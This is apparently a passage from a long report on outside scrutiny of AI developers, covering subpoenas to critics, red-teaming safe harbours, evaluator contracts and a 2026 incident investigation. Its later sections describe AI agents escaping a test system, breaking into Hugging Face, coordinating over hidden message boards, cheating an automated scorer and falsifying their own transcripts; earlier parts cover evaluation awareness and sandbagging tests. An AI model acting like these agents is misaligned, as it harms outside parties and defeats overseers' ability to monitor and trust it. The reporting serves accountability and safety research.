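The letter took away Facebook's legal excuse but did not restore the researchers' accounts. Levine wrote that it was not the FTC's role to resolve individual disputes between Facebook and others. The Knight First Amendment Institute, whose lawyers represented Edelson and McCoy, could only call on Facebook to reinstate them. The FTC had spoken up because Facebook had used its name, and it might have had no reason to do so if Facebook had cited its own terms from the start.

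### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

Tyler Johnston is the founder and only employee of The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies. It had published *The OpenAI Files*, a 50-page report on how OpenAI had changed since its early days. On the evening of 19 August 2025, Johnston's roommate texted him that a man was at the door with legal documents, according to Field's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (2025).

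The documents were a subpoena, a legally binding demand for evidence, which OpenAI had issued in its defence against Elon Musk. Musk was suing the company for allegedly betraying its founding mission as a charity. Particle News reported that at least seven non-profits said they had received subpoenas. In those that reporters saw, OpenAI asked for information about donors and for all communications that mentioned Musk, Meta or Zuckerberg. Of the seven groups, only Encode, which campaigns on AI policy, had played any part in the lawsuit. It had filed a brief supporting Musk's side.

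OpenAI also sought private communications about SB 53, a California AI safety bill, according to subpoena recipients quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. It demanded all of The Midas Project's communications with journalists, lawmakers and others.

OpenAI's Jason Kwon said that the company wanted to preserve evidence and find out whether its critics had coordinated with Musk or taken money from its competitors. He argued that Encode had joined the case by siding with Musk, and that a subpoena was not a lawsuit against it. A sheriff had delivered Encode's subpoena, which Kwon called standard practice. He also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, saying that it had only submitted comments on harmonising the bill with other standards, The Decoder reported.

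The Midas Project, Encode and the San Francisco Foundation, which had also received a subpoena, all denied that Musk had funded them. Johnston said he would gladly have told OpenAI so if asked. He had publicly described Musk's own AI company, xAI, as so badly run that it made OpenAI look saintly. He said that insurers had refused to cover The Midas Project because of news about the subpoena. If so, the subpoena seriously harmed the group before any court considered whether he had to comply.

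Kwon's explanation is most convincing for Encode, because a company facing a lawsuit can reasonably ask who is behind a brief filed against it. It's less clear how private messages about a California bill could show whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Lawyers often start with very broad demands and expect to bargain, so the breadth of these subpoenas doesn't prove that OpenAI meant to intimidate anyone. But a group with one employee has to find and pay a lawyer before it can bargain, and OpenAI must have known how small some of these groups were. Some OpenAI employees also publicly questioned the subpoenas.

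The courts dealt mainly with Musk's claims. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case to a jury, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026). OpenAI had won by late May, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright Suits* (2026). That doesn't confirm OpenAI's suspicions about the non-profits, since Musk could have lost whether or not he had coordinated with them. Earlier in the case, the court had accepted Encode's brief but rejected one from former OpenAI employees because it contained factual claims and did not help with the legal questions.

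### Terms of service and safe harbours

A company can stop an outside tester without the expense of going to court. Users of an AI product accept terms of service that typically forbid trying to get harmful output from the model, which testers must do to find out whether the safeguards work. The company can then close the tester's account, which may end the study, or threaten to sue.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, reported that developers often said they supported independent research but did not state clearly which tests their policies allowed. It also reported that many researchers hesitated to red-team OpenAI's models (attack them to find weaknesses), even though the company was often lax about enforcing its rules. Unclear rules deter the most cautious researchers and let the company enforce them later against a critic it dislikes.

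The image-generation company Midjourney went further after Gary Marcus, an AI researcher, and Reid Southen, an artist, reported that its program had a "visual plagiarism problem". It changed its terms to threaten people who did such research with suspension or legal action. The terms warned users that if they knowingly infringed someone's intellectual property and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". A tester can only show that the program copies protected images by getting it to copy one, so the warning could apply to the test.

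Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers make two promises to researchers, a legal one not to sue them and a technical one not to suspend their accounts. The NYU case suggests why the second promise is needed, since Facebook could act against Edelson and McCoy without suing them. In 2025 Longpre and a larger group proposed that developers also run programmes for reporting many kinds of flaws, with standard forms and legal protection for those who report them.

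Some companies already had safe harbours in 2024, but these covered only security research, not other good-faith work. They might have protected a tester who found a way into other people's accounts, but not one who found that a model was biased towards white job applicants or reproduced an artist's work. A researcher therefore has to check which flaws a company's policy covers, and whether the company promises not to close her account as well as not to sue her.

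A researcher also needs to know who will judge whether she is acting in good faith. Facebook described the NYU project as unauthorised scraping, and a company that makes this judgement alone can use it to exclude its critics. Longpre and colleagues suggested letting universities or other trusted outsiders help decide which researchers qualify.

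## Contracts for testing models before release

Testers invited by a developer already have permission to attack the model, so they don't need a safe harbour. They often get a version that the public never sees. In return they sign a contract, and OpenAI's published terms generally require testers to get the company's approval before they share their findings with anyone else.

### How invited testing works

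OpenAI has given outside teams early versions of its models since GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. METR published its first report, on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, the same month. By September 2026, METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* listed fifteen reports, and METR had worked with the developer on twelve. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, which METR tested without the companies' involvement. An evaluator can normally test a model independently only once it is public.

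Developers choose which outsiders test their models. OpenAI looks for organisations with expertise in a particular danger and uses them in three ways. In an independent evaluation, an outside team applies its own methods. For GPT-5, such teams examined whether the model would deceive its overseers, how well it could plan laboratory work and how well it could hack. In a methodology review, like the one for gpt-oss, outsiders criticise OpenAI's tests instead of running their own. In the third approach, specialists try a model on problems from their field. Biology experts worked through their own scenarios with ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and scored how much the model would help someone like themselves compared with a novice.

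By default, testers get a version that OpenAI means to release. It grants more when it thinks the test requires it. Each kind of access answers a different question:

| Access | What an evaluator can find out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Version meant for the public | Whether a user can get past the safeguards | OpenAI's default |
| Model with safeguards reduced or removed | What the model could do if someone defeated the safeguards | The biology experts' scenarios |
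| Reasoning traces, the model's written working | Whether the model noticed the test or took a shortcut | METR and Apollo Research, since GPT-5 |
| Internal documents | Whether the developer's evidence supports its safety claims | METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports |

Besides contributing to the system card, an evaluator may publish its own report with OpenAI's approval, as METR, Apollo and the security company Irregular have done.

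### Why questions and answers are not enough

Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that testing a model only through its interface cannot support strong claims about safety. Testers can prove that a model is capable of giving a harmful answer by getting one, but they cannot rule out harmful answers to requests they haven't tried.

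If an evaluator sends a model n randomly chosen requests and sees no failure, she can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 3,000 clean answers, the model could still fail once in every thousand requests. A service that handles 100 million requests a day might then give 100,000 harmful answers. Even this assumes that users send the same kinds of requests as the evaluator, but an attacker keeps looking for one that works.

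An evaluator with the model's weights can search more efficiently for requests that get past its safeguards, by calculating which changes to a request make a forbidden answer more likely. She can also retrain the model a little to see whether a dangerous ability comes back. If it does, the safety training had only suppressed the ability without removing it.

Reading a model's reasoning is a smaller step, but it has already changed how evaluators interpret some results. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which Apollo led GPT-5.5 to believe that high scores might get it blocked from release. The model still answered correctly, which suggested that it wasn't sandbagging. But when Apollo read the reasoning traces, it found clear signs in 52% of the samples, and none in the comparison samples, that the model suspected a test of its alignment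 (whether it would act as its developers intended). The model may therefore have behaved well because it thought it was being tested.

Closer review can also make a model seem less capable. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take humans about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from exploiting flaws in the tests. Excluding those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours.

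Later work examines how developers could grant deeper access safely. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) calls for controlled access to a model's internals and to records of its training data, with layers of protection against hackers and dishonest insiders. Under the EU's code of practice, companies are expected to give evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code doesn't settle what counts as appropriate.

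But deeper access won't make a test conclusive. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it was "very difficult" to know whether researchers could learn much from results beyond the settings they had tested.

### Short tests and missing information

OpenAI disputed the complaint that it had cut testing from months to days. It told the Financial Times that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient, and that the early versions it tested were basically identical to the models it released. Automation saves time when testers know what to look for, but it helps less with dangers nobody has thought of yet.

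The American testing institute CAISI, for instance, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent and at first thought that attackers couldn't use them. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), further analysis showed that combining the flaws with another attack worked about half the time. CAISI began testing with early access and continued after the release. If it had stopped at its first conclusion, it would have wrongly told OpenAI that attackers couldn't use the flaws.

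Evaluators can run short of computing power as well as time. When the UK's AI Security Institute raised the computing budget for a hacking test tenfold, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI recommends that evaluators describe such a score as a lower bound. Many evaluators depend on developers for computing power. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it free use of their models. A developer could therefore weaken a test by providing less computing power, without changing the evaluator's fee or conclusions.

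OpenAI has met at least part of the demand for more information. In April 2025, METR complained about missing information on o3. Since the release of GPT-5 that August, METR and Apollo have been able to read reasoning traces in their OpenAI evaluations. OpenAI now also advises evaluators on getting the best performance out of its models, and asks those measuring capability to run at least one test in Codex, its coding tool.

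A company's advice to evaluators on how to test its model should lead them to find more dangerous abilities, because a stripped-down test can badly underestimate what the model can do. However, the company also benefits commercially when its models look capable.

### What OpenAI's contracts allow testers to publish

In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside testers. Some clauses bind a "Supplier", who performs services for OpenAI, and others bind a "Researcher", who gets more freedom.

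A supplier may use its results in non-commercial research, but must submit the work to OpenAI and get written approval "prior to any publication or disclosure". OpenAI says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the clause doesn't limit its reasons for refusing approval or set a deadline for its reply. In some cases OpenAI apparently owns the work and licenses it back to the supplier.

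The definition of confidential information covers almost everything a supplier might want to report:

- anything it learns about OpenAI's business, products or research while doing the work
- its own work product
- the outputs of models that are not public on the proposed publication date
- the terms of the contract

The clause on unreleased models also applies to individual versions of a model. OpenAI gives testers early versions, which it may alter before launch. If the version they tested is never released, its outputs can remain confidential after OpenAI releases a model with the same name. Even a version that is "basically identical" to the released one might count as unreleased.

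The terms are also confidential, so a supplier can't freely explain to readers what it was not allowed to publish. OpenAI's old exit agreements similarly kept departing staff from discussing the agreements' terms. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing these excerpts, since its testers would have needed permission to do so.

OpenAI promises in the accompanying post never to make payment depend on the results, but the contract excerpts don't include this promise. The full contracts may well include it. They may also contain exceptions to the confidentiality rules that OpenAI left out of the excerpts, which it described only as illustrative.

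### What a tester may say about a serious flaw

Suppose a small company is testing an unreleased OpenAI model under the supplier terms. Three weeks before launch, it finds that the safeguards against weapons requests fail in one language.

The company can tell OpenAI immediately and in full, since finding such flaws is its job. It can't tell Anthropic, whose model may have the same weakness, or ask another evaluator to check the finding, unless OpenAI agrees. It can't tell a journalist either. The published supplier terms contain no exception for warning a government. The researcher terms allow disclosures required by a law or court order, but that wouldn't cover a tester who decides on her own to warn someone. Whistleblower laws might protect her despite the contract, though she would need a lawyer to find out.

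OpenAI then decides whether to fix the flaw, delay the launch or release the model as it is. It can describe the finding in its own words in the system card. The excerpts don't require it to do any of these things or to tell the tester what it decided.

After launch, the supplier still needs approval to publish its results. A researcher can test the public version and publish what she finds in it without asking. But if OpenAI has fixed the flaw, the public version won't show it, and she would need approval to reveal that the company nearly released a model with broken safeguards. Her duty of confidentiality ends two years after OpenAI disclosed the information to her, except for trade secrets. The supplier excerpt has no such time limit.

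If OpenAI uses the model internally but doesn't release it, neither tester will have a public version to test. The danger to outsiders may be smaller, but they are also less likely to hear about it.

A 2023 version of OpenAI's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy* gave people who reported ordinary security holes in its products a slightly clearer timetable. They also had to wait for permission to publish, but the company aimed to give it within 90 days.

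OpenAI has allowed some criticism to be published. It approved METR's report on GPT-5 and Apollo's on o1, and METR was able to warn publicly that its own o3 tests were weak. It is much harder to know how often OpenAI has refused approval, because a refusal is also something a supplier learns about OpenAI during the work, and so may itself be confidential. Evaluators working inside OpenAI have since negotiated somewhat different terms.

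### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has also worked with Anthropic on tests of several Claude models, most recently Opus 5.5 in September 2026. METR names Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners, but none of its fifteen model reports covers a Google model, so readers can't use them to check what Google publishes about Gemini, its main family of models. The lack of a report doesn't show that Google DeepMind allows less testing, since a company can let outsiders test a model without a public report.

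The Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes outside assessments as a complement to internal assessments, first of what the model can do and then of whether its safeguards are adequate. Anthropic has gone further in one respect by letting METR review its full written argument about a danger, including passages withheld from the public.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was the first of these reviews. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that later contributed to a catastrophe. METR received redacted and unredacted drafts of the report, so it could also judge the redactions, as well as other material. It agreed with Anthropic's assessment of the risk.

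In March 2026 METR reviewed two versions of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. It published both reviews and an appendix on how they differed, so readers could see a safety argument that Anthropic was still revising. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the second version generally represented the evidence clearly but needed more analysis in places. METR also promised another review if the final public text changed in ways that affected its opinion, so Anthropic could not quietly publish a weaker text under METR's endorsement.

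METR was more critical two months later, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risk of AI taking over AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) doubted evidence from a survey, because METR's own research had found that people answer such questions unreliably. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research well before it could do all of the work, and that this faster progress might itself be dangerous.

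These reviews are more informative than a paragraph in a system card because METR sets out its disagreements in its own document. But Anthropic chose the question and wrote the argument that METR reviewed, and an evaluator who started from scratch might have asked about something else. The 2026 reviews also covered only Opus 4.6 and, in the case of AI research, less capable models, not the stronger Claude Mythos Preview. They appeared after Opus 4.6 was on sale, which gave METR more time but meant that its criticisms could not affect the decision to release the model.

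### The AEF-1 standard

Evaluators have also tried to agree among themselves on minimum terms. The AI Evaluator Forum published a standard called AEF-1 on 4 December 2025, about two weeks after OpenAI released its contract excerpts. According to Transluce's *Governance*, the non-profit founded and chairs the Forum.

AEF-1 comes with a checklist. Its conditions on independence bar the developer from controlling the evaluator organisationally or financially, and require the evaluator to disclose possible conflicts of interest, including any shares that a competitor of the developer holds in the evaluator. The evaluator must state whether anyone working on the evaluation is also employed by the developer or a direct competitor.

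METR has adopted the checklist, using it in a risk report in May 2026 and in an assessment of Anthropic that November. The Forum has twelve member organisations, but it isn't clear how many of the others use it. Developers don't have to accept the checklist's conditions.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that the employment question covers only the present. Medical and scientific journals usually ask about recent years as well, and PNAS asks about the previous 48 months. During METR's November assessment, one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, but METR could correctly answer "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. METR appears to have disclosed the talks itself, so the problem is mainly with the question. Bak-Coleman also notes that AEF-1 would require an evaluator to disclose a competitor's stake in it but wouldn't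 expressly forbid the competitor from controlling the evaluator.

The Forum could easily add questions about past jobs and pending offers. But excluding everyone who answered yes would rule out many of the people who know how to evaluate these models, because they learned to do so at the companies that build them. Disclosure also can't do much about an evaluator's hope of being invited back, another concern Bak-Coleman raises, as long as the developer decides whom to invite.

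### Outside hacking tests after the summer of 2026

In the summer of 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and Irregular told OpenAI that its models had exceeded the permitted limits during external hacking tests. These incidents were separate from the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) announced on 4 August that it would review its approach to such tests over the following weeks.

The review was to cover how OpenAI identifies the riskier tests, agrees their scope and handles requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. It was also to set expectations for isolating and monitoring a model, and for when testers should stop. OpenAI promised a clearer procedure for reporting incidents and said it would consult evaluators, testing institutes and other developers. It said it wanted to preserve the value of independent testing.

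That was a promise to review the rules, and it's unclear what new rules resulted. In August, OpenAI tightened security for work involving its Astra model and for all other hacking-related work. It paused many training runs and evaluations until it could move them to better-protected systems, moving safety work first. It's unclear from OpenAI's description whether tests run by outsiders had to meet the same requirements.

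No evaluator seems to have complained publicly that OpenAI reduced its access because of the incidents. A reduction might be justified, since a model that escapes a test can harm people who never agreed to take part. But evaluators weaken the safeguards to find out what a model could do for someone who had defeated them. If OpenAI allowed this less often, the tests would be safer, but a low score would be less reassuring. In May, OpenAI had asked evaluators to report which tools and safeguards the tested model had. Reports that follow this advice should eventually show whether the terms changed.

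## The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and the dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from a closed test system and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI announced the attack on 21 July and later described it as a "warning shot" for the world, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article "California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public" (2026).

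On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let METR and Redwood Research examine what the agents had done. The investigators saw far more than outside testers usually see before a release. About five weeks after they published their findings, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including one who had been METR's main technical contact at the company.

### How two days became six

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried out the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who joined them as a contractor. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives a dated account of their working conditions, which evaluators rarely provide.

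The agreement listed seven questions. Six resembled those METR had just proposed for such investigations: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and whether they worked together. The seventh, which OpenAI added, was whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour.

OpenAI also chose the period covered, from 26 June to 13 July. The investigators agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or the company's own inquiry and planned repairs. They also did not examine how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. According to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and continued to compromise the company's systems after 13 July, but the agreement covered neither activity.

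The first visit ran from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. The investigators started with about 80 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning, and OpenAI supplied about 200 more at their request. It also gave them the full contents of the agents' main message board, but only late on the last day. In their first report to OpenAI, the investigators wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions.

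On 3 August the outside investigators proposed a broader set of records. They offered to publish without it as long as they could describe what was missing, and OpenAI chose this option because collecting everything would have taken much longer. OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August to ask about the existing records and continue their analysis.

By 7 August the investigators had estimated how much of the agents' activity was missing from their transcripts. They picked 100 messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could match only three of those to an agent. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then offered the investigators a third visit and a much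 fuller set of transcripts.

That visit took place on 15 and 16 August. OpenAI provided about 1,200 transcripts, this time selected by a simple search whose terms the investigators knew. This brought the total to about 1,300, from agents that accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. The investigators learned only then that some agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts. They would have missed this, one of their main findings, if the work had ended after two days as planned.

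OpenAI didn't have to invite the investigators back for a third visit, and its staff were busy with their own inquiry. METR thanks the company for its openness and calls the exercise an excellent precedent. But the investigators' insistence on stating the gap in their evidence probably also helped secure the third visit. Without that visit, OpenAI would have had to point to an outside report in which the investigators said they had seen a minority of the evidence.

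### What the investigators could not do

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has also said that outsiders trying to find the root causes of an incident like this would need to run the models involved, reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. At OpenAI, the investigators read transcripts and spoke to nine researchers in some depth, but they could not run the internal research prototype that had done most of the damage. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the prototype after the attack and that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

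There was also far too much material for three people to read, so the investigators handed most of the analysis to AI agents. These produced well over a thousand pages and made mistakes that sometimes went unnoticed for a while. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a released OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. It tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had put a harmless-sounding label on a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, and GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make clear that the label was deceptive.

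The investigators found no deliberate lies in the analysis but said they might have missed some. That possibility weakens their account of the agents' motives more than their basic counts, since OpenAI's researchers could check some of the counts. The problem is hard to avoid. METR thinks people could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI, and using another company's model would have meant sending OpenAI's confidential transcripts to a competitor.

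### Payment, redactions and tone

As usual, METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it values at about $400,000.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. METR could therefore tell readers what it had agreed not to look at, whereas OpenAI's ordinary suppliers need permission to discuss their terms.

The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property, so the investigators paraphrased others and marked them as paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some information about how it had trained and used the prototype. According to a statement at the front of the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where marked in the text.

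Besides the redactions, OpenAI influenced the investigators' report by commenting on several drafts between 2 and 24 August. The investigators changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. They did not see OpenAI's own report before it came out.

In a footnote, the three investigators admit to a pressure unrelated to fees. METR needs good relations with AI companies, and they knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next accident. They write that this concern "impacted judgment calls we made while navigating the drafting, editing and redaction process", but they stand by their substantive claims.

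Bak-Coleman's worry about evaluators who hope to be invited back clearly applies here. Readers can guess that the pressure led to gentler wording and fewer fights over redactions, but they can't tell which sentences it affected. Still, the investigators published several things that OpenAI must have disliked. Other evaluators presumably feel the same pressure but don't mention it, so it would be unfair to trust METR less than them for mentioning it.

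Some readers blamed OpenAI for the terms. One commenter on the LessWrong forum's version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* objected that the company had demanded very restrictive conditions and then taken full credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States. If companies would not grant this voluntarily, the commenter wanted a law requiring it after serious incidents.

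### What the outsiders added to OpenAI's report

OpenAI and the investigators both published their reports on 26 August. OpenAI's is 37 pages long and the investigators' is 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Both attribute the attack mainly to the research prototype. METR estimates that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the prototype and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

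OpenAI investigated the questions it had excluded from METR's agreement itself. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes an effort to find out why the existing safeguards failed and how to prevent a repeat. OpenAI disclosed that there had been warning signs weeks before the breach and that agents had gained administrator-level access to part of its cloud systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). It hired the security company CrowdStrike, among other advisers, to validate key findings. This gives readers some reassurance, but METR and Redwood did not confirm any of OpenAI's claims.

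The outside investigators gave a much fuller account of how the agents behaved. They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had sent one another over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. Korbak, the researcher who dealt with METR, later credited METR with revealing the scale of the incident.

The investigators also looked for the agents' motive. The agents were taking a hacking test in which perhaps 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks were impossible to complete as instructed, and many agents began looking for ways to cheat. They seem to have wanted Hugging Face's files less for the answers than for information about how the automated scoring worked.

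The agents' written reasoning showed that they often recognised the attack as outside their task, and sometimes as unethical, but this very rarely stopped them. A search of the transcripts found between three and six agents that had considered alerting a human, and none did. Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. These were small trials, and the agents' reasoning suggested that they wanted to fool the automated scorer and had little interest in deceiving people. The investigators caution that they might have missed larger or subtler falsification.

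*OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary on LessWrong, complained that OpenAI's report contains essentially no direct quotations from the models' reasoning or from its staff's. The omission matters because OpenAI described a failure of its safeguards, which a company can fix by building better ones. The outside investigators quoted agents that carried on after writing that they were out of bounds, and better safeguards wouldn't change that tendency. OpenAI's report correctly calls the behaviour misaligned, but it contains little evidence for judging how serious the problem is.

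### The dismissals

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang around the beginning of October. The Indian Express reported that all three had been instrumental in investigating the attack. The Wall Street Journal broke the news of the dismissals on 1 October in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said at the time that the employees had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

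On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's board members, safety committees and advisers. They wrote that they had acted "within the working norms of the time" and had discussed their outside contacts with board members and top executives. They denied being the source of an article in The Information about new OpenAI model designs that would be harder to monitor. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, and the letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Wang had once clicked on a sensitive email by accident and told an executive about it.

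METR's investigation depended on monitorability, the extent to which people can follow what a model is doing, especially by reading its written reasoning. The three researchers urged OpenAI to preserve it, and to keep its promise to bring outside safety auditors into the company rather than use the dismissals as a pretext for backing out.

They gave more personal accounts on social media. Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a guard then took his badge and walked him out. He says the only reason the company gave was the way he had communicated with METR, and that it gave him no details and nothing in writing. Korbak believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said the company told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this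 as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

OpenAI replied on 9 October with a statement that Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes at length. The company wrote that a thorough investigation had found clear policy violations and a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published". It said it forgave good-faith mistakes and had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It didn't describe the violations, because it generally keeps employment matters private. It also said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors and agreed with the three that the whole industry should commit to preserving monitorability.

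### The case for each side

OpenAI's position is stronger than its short statement makes it sound. The company had let outsiders read over a thousand unredacted transcripts, on the understanding that it would decide which confidential details they could publish. That arrangement depended on trusting the employees who dealt with the outsiders, because a single message could reveal something the company had decided to withhold. Korbak's job was to talk to METR, but that didn't entitle him to tell it everything. If he or the others knowingly broke the rules, OpenAI would have had good reason to dismiss them, whatever they thought about AI safety.

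The company's later conduct fits this account fairly well. It publicly agreed with the letter's main technical demand, and in November it reached agreements with outside assessors. A company that dismissed the three to escape outside scrutiny would probably have delayed those agreements. If OpenAI has found something worse than what the three described, the public has so far heard only the part of the story more favourable to them.

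The researchers can reply that OpenAI has not identified any improper disclosure. Privacy may explain why the company won't tell the public what Korbak did, but not why it wouldn't tell him. He was its main technical contact with METR during an investigation that embarrassed the company, and he had been raising an uncomfortable subject for months. The three say they had coordinated their outside contacts with people at the very top of OpenAI. In its reply, OpenAI disputed neither this nor Korbak's description of the meeting.

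Both sides may be partly right. The phrase "working norms of the time" could mean that everyday practice was looser than the written policy. OpenAI might have tolerated informal sharing in the summer, when it needed METR's help quickly, and enforced the policy strictly in the autumn. The three would then have broken a rule, as OpenAI says, while doing what colleagues and managers expected of them. In that case, the fairness of the dismissals would depend on whether anyone had warned them that enforcement had become stricter.

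Both sides accept that OpenAI dismissed the three, that it cited the handling of sensitive information, and that Korbak had worked with METR. Most of the rest depends on records that the public can't see:

| Disputed point | OpenAI's position | The researchers' position | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak's contact with METR | By his account, a manager objected to how he communicated | Talking to METR was his job | His messages to METR |
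| Balesni's contact with safety organisations | By his account, he talked to them too much | He removed sensitive details before sharing material | The documents he sent |
| Wang and the sensitive email | No explanation in its reply | She clicked by accident and told an executive | Access logs and her message to the executive |
| The Information's article | No mention in its reply | None of them was the source | OpenAI's investigation file, if it traced the leak |
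| The real motive | Policy violations and lost trust | Safety concerns and work with outsiders | Records of how OpenAI treated others who broke the same rules |

Parties outside OpenAI also have evidence. METR presumably still has some of what Korbak wrote to it, and Balesni's contacts may have kept what he sent them. The recipients could say whether anything surprised them. However, they may have signed confidentiality agreements, and an outside safety organisation has an interest in defending people who were open with it. A reviewer whom both sides trusted could read the messages without publishing them, much as METR read the unredacted transcripts.

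### The effect on staff who remained

The three warned that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak and to work as they had before. "We were not the first to be pushed out of OpenAI under suspicious circumstances," Wang wrote, and earlier dismissals at the company had led to similar disputes. But almost all the evidence that the dismissals deterred others comes from the three themselves. They knew many people at OpenAI and may well have heard from them, but they had a strong interest in showing that the dismissals did harm. OpenAI says its researchers argue about safety every day, often very critically, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*.

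Even if OpenAI acted properly, there is good reason to expect some effect. When a company dismisses someone for the way he talked to an evaluator but doesn't say which remark was the problem, his colleagues can't tell which conversations are safe, and the cautious ones may avoid them all. OpenAI could reduce the damage without discussing anyone's personnel file by publishing clear rules on what staff may tell an outside assessor and whom to ask when unsure.

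This silence would also hurt evaluators. During the August investigation, METR relied on OpenAI's researchers to explain how the company had assembled its data, and praised them for being forthcoming. A future team could have the same contract and as many days on site but learn less because nobody wants to be its main contact. Wang said that OpenAI's leaders told people they strongly agreed with the letter, but employees deciding whether to answer a question from METR will probably pay more attention to what happened to Korbak.

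Engadget noted that the dismissals also drew lawmakers' attention. California's government was probably the first to take OpenAI to court over the attack itself, and it had powers that METR lacked.

### California's lawsuit

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, opened a formal investigation of the attack in September 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). He served OpenAI with a subpoena that month or the next (accounts differ). On 16 November he filed a lawsuit in San Francisco Superior Court against the OpenAI Foundation and the company it oversees.

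Bonta argues that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tested its models, in breach of the state's unfair competition law, and that the tests themselves are a public nuisance. Californian law defines a public nuisance as something that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. He wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the alleged misconduct. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) explains that the state also seeks up to $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves.

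The opening paragraphs of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* don't mention METR or the three dismissals, but they do address the subjects that METR agreed not to examine. Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, that it ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and that it broke its own internal policies. He blames a culture that puts growth and speed before safety. He also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure counts incidents of varying kinds, so it doesn't mean there were 80 attacks like the one on Hugging Face.

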